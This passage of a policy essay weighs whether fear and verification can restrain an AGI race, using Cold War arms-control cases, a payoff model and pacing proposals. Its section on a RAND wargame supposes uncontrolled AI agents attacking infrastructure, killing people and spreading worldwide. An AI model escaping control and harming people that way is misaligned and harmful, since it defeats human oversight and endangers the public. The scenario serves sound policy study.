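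Doubt did not stop the next administration either. According to the minutes of a March 5 meeting of the National Security Council (1969), David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, said there was "no simple rationale or basis for going ahead". Nine days later Nixon announced that he would go ahead with a system to protect missile silos. That August the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop it.

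The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side to two sites, had several causes. The American system was expensive, Senate support for it was wavering, and the Soviets had come to fear American technology more than they trusted their own. Supporters of the American system say that starting to build it gave the Soviets a reason to bargain. If they are right, unilateral American restraint would have made the treaty less likely.

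Compliance with the treaty was also easy to check, because a missile defense needs enormous radars that take years to build. In 1983 American satellites found a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviets eventually admitted the violation.

| | Biological weapons | Hydrogen bomb | Missile defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value American officials expected | Low | High | Low against a large attack |
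| Cost | Small | Uncertain | Very large |
| American politics | Favored giving it up | Favored building it | Divided |
| Could outsiders catch a cheat? | Hardly | Probably, at the first test | Yes |
| Result | American restraint, Soviet cheating | No restraint | A treaty that lasted 30 years |

The American choice in all three cases is consistent with the technology's expected military value. Verification seems to matter more for whether an agreement lasts. But three famous decisions by one country can't establish a general rule.

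### Raising the cost of disaster

In the two-state game, racing was always best for each state when it believed there was a 40% chance that being first would bring a decisive advantage (*p* = 0.4). Suppose both states become more afraid of losing control of AGI, so that each one's expected loss from disaster rises from 30 to 45 if one state races, and from 50 to 65 if both do.

| What one state expects at *p* = 0.4 | Disaster costs of 30 and 50 | Disaster costs of 45 and 65 |
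|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races and its rival holds back | +10 | −5 |
| It holds back and its rival races | −70 | −85 |
| Both race | −50 | −65 |

A state no longer does better by racing when its rival holds back, so two states that trust each other will both hold back. But if its rival is racing, a state still does better by racing too (−65 instead of −85). It should race if it thinks the rival is more than 20% likely to race. If only one state becomes more afraid, the other still races, so the frightened one does too.

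Greater fear of disaster doesn't solve this if it raises the expected loss by the same amount whether one state races or both do. A state will hold back against a racer only if a second racer adds more than 40 to the expected loss, and here it adds 20. If the expected loss were 45 with one racer and 90 with two, both states would hold back whatever the other did. Someone arguing for restraint therefore has to show both that AGI is dangerous and that two careless programs are much more dangerous than one.

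Abraham and colleagues conclude from their model that governments need ways to verify each other's restraint. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of adversaries restraining themselves because they recognized a shared danger, but it is a poor example because one of the two main adversaries was cheating.

Several of the historical beliefs also apply to AGI. An official who expects a rival to copy or steal an American model within months has less reason to rush, unless a lead of a few months would be decisive. An official who thinks AGI will be only modestly useful has little reason to fund a crash program, but may still want to buy whatever the companies produce. Fear of losing control is the belief most specific to AI. American practitioners in the IST survey took that danger seriously, but the outcome of the game also depends on what Chinese leaders believe and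 on whether each side knows what the other believes.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND tested how people might respond if that fear came true. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which was run four times from the spring of 2025. Players acted as the president's senior advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They didn't know who was responsible until a week later in the story, when they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

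Once players knew that AI agents were to blame for the attack, all four groups called international cooperation, including with China, vital. They wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up before any such crisis. But if China was behind the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. They could not easily do both, so cooperation depended on identifying the attacker quickly, which players did not think the government could do.

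The exercise is limited evidence that fear produces restraint. The organizers told players that the AI was definitely out of control, but real officials might doubt this for weeks. Players were also responding to a disaster already under way, whereas restraint would mean giving something up beforehand. In every group, some players wanted a plan to keep developing AI during the attack because they expected to need it for defense. RAND counted only 17 current or former government officials among the 50 participants. The players advised only the American side, and a Chinese group given the same facts might have suspected an American weapon.

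### Riding out the transition

Under Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. It would not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War, when each superpower became safer once its nuclear forces could survive a first strike.

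In the game, if a state can withstand whatever its rival's AGI does, losing the race hurts it less and the winner gains less. If the disaster costs stay at their higher level but the gain and the loss fall from 100 to 40, a state that holds back while its rival races expects −61, compared with −65 if it races too. Holding back is then its best choice whatever the rival does, which was not the case when only the disaster costs were raised.

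The strategy depends on building countermeasures quickly enough. If an AGI improved itself quickly, a defense that took a year to build might be useless by the time it was ready. Chinese officials might also see hardened American data centers as preparation for a fight, another instance of the security dilemma.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack AI projects. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country should subtract the harm from accidents and misuse when it counts its gains from AI, which would make managing risk well a way to compete. This argument may appeal to officers who would otherwise see restraint as a favor to a rival and reject it.

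### When doubt makes a military cautious

Low confidence in a technology can also restrain its use. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes three stages that a military may go through. At first, people trust a new system more than it deserves and stop checking it for mistakes. The system then becomes better than people think, which Horowitz calls a "trust gap". With experience, their expectations come to match its performance. Horowitz, a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, writes about particular uses of AI in nuclear forces, not AGI.

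The first stage is the most dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. An officer who trusted the system more might have passed the warning on. A trust gap makes that mistake less likely, and Horowitz thinks a small one could be useful in missile warning. But it may also lead officers to ignore a system that would have spotted a false alarm.

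Ignorance does not reliably produce this useful doubt, since Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI tended to be overconfident in it. Even a military that distrusts AI may use it if frightened enough. Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that their nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate. By that reasoning, North Korea would be more tempted to automate than the United States. Protecting a rival's confidence in its nuclear forces could therefore encourage restraint more than warning it about AI software.

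The clearest official restraint so far is the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz sees this as evidence of a shared interest in avoiding accidental war. But the agreement has no means of verification, and it leaves both countries free to use AI in warning systems or to suggest targets. Leaders also have strong reasons of their own to keep that decision for themselves. As with Nixon's renunciation, the two countries gave up something that hardly anyone in charge wanted, so the agreement is weak evidence that either would give up an AI system it did want.

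### The pacing proposals of late 2026

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that AI companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If China is three to five months behind, as Representative McCaul believes, one such wait would use up between 40% and all of the American lead, unless Chinese companies waited too. An official who thinks the lead is decisive will find that unacceptable, but one who thinks an untested model is the greater danger may consider it a good use of the lead.

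Companies' caution can also slow the armed forces directly. The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, but Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. The Pentagon could still negotiate earlier access.

In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The companies restricted access to what they had found but announced no pause. The agency protects secret government communications, so it had an obvious reason to fear this capability. Its request doesn't show that defense officials want to slow AI in general.

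Prime Minister Andy Burnham of Britain wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and plans to pursue this through the G20 in 2027. Eleven days before Burnham called for this, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Both governments could still sign a general statement about human control, as the United States and China did in 2024, but an agreement on how fast to build AI would require them to commit to much more.

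### Is verification good enough?

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors can measure physical properties. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can establish that an AI model is safe. Some contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues also think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, and suggest an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

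An agreement to slow down, though, would require each side to know whether the other was secretly racing, not to prove that a model is safe, and even an imperfect answer could be enough. Suppose a government should race if the chance that its rival is cheating is above 20%, and it puts that chance at 30%. If inspectors who would catch a secret program 60% of the time find nothing, the estimate falls to about 15%, and holding back is again the better choice. If they would catch it only 30% of the time, the estimate falls to about 23%, and the government should still race.

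Nobody knows which figure is closer for AI. Satellites can't see what a data center's chips are doing, so inspectors would probably need access to the computers or their records, and both governments would worry about giving away secrets.

### Who would report the danger?

Fear of a technology can restrain a military only if someone reports the danger, and the people who know a program best often depend on it. According to a handwritten note on the staff summary from the 1969 review, everyone except the Joint Chiefs agreed to keep only defensive research. The Joint Chiefs may have sincerely wanted to preserve an option, but they also represented the services that would lose the weapons.

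Military services see the dangers of one another's programs more easily than the dangers of their own. In October 1949, while the Navy was competing with the Air Force for money, Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie told Congress that bombing cities was morally wrong. Little more than a decade later, the Navy had submarines carrying nuclear missiles that could destroy cities. Ofstie may have been sincere, but the Navy dropped its objection once it had a suitable weapon of its own.

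An officer who runs an AI program could likewise sincerely conclude that its failures are minor. A rival service might exaggerate them, so its warning would need checking too. The Pentagon's operational test office could do some of that checking if it had enough staff.
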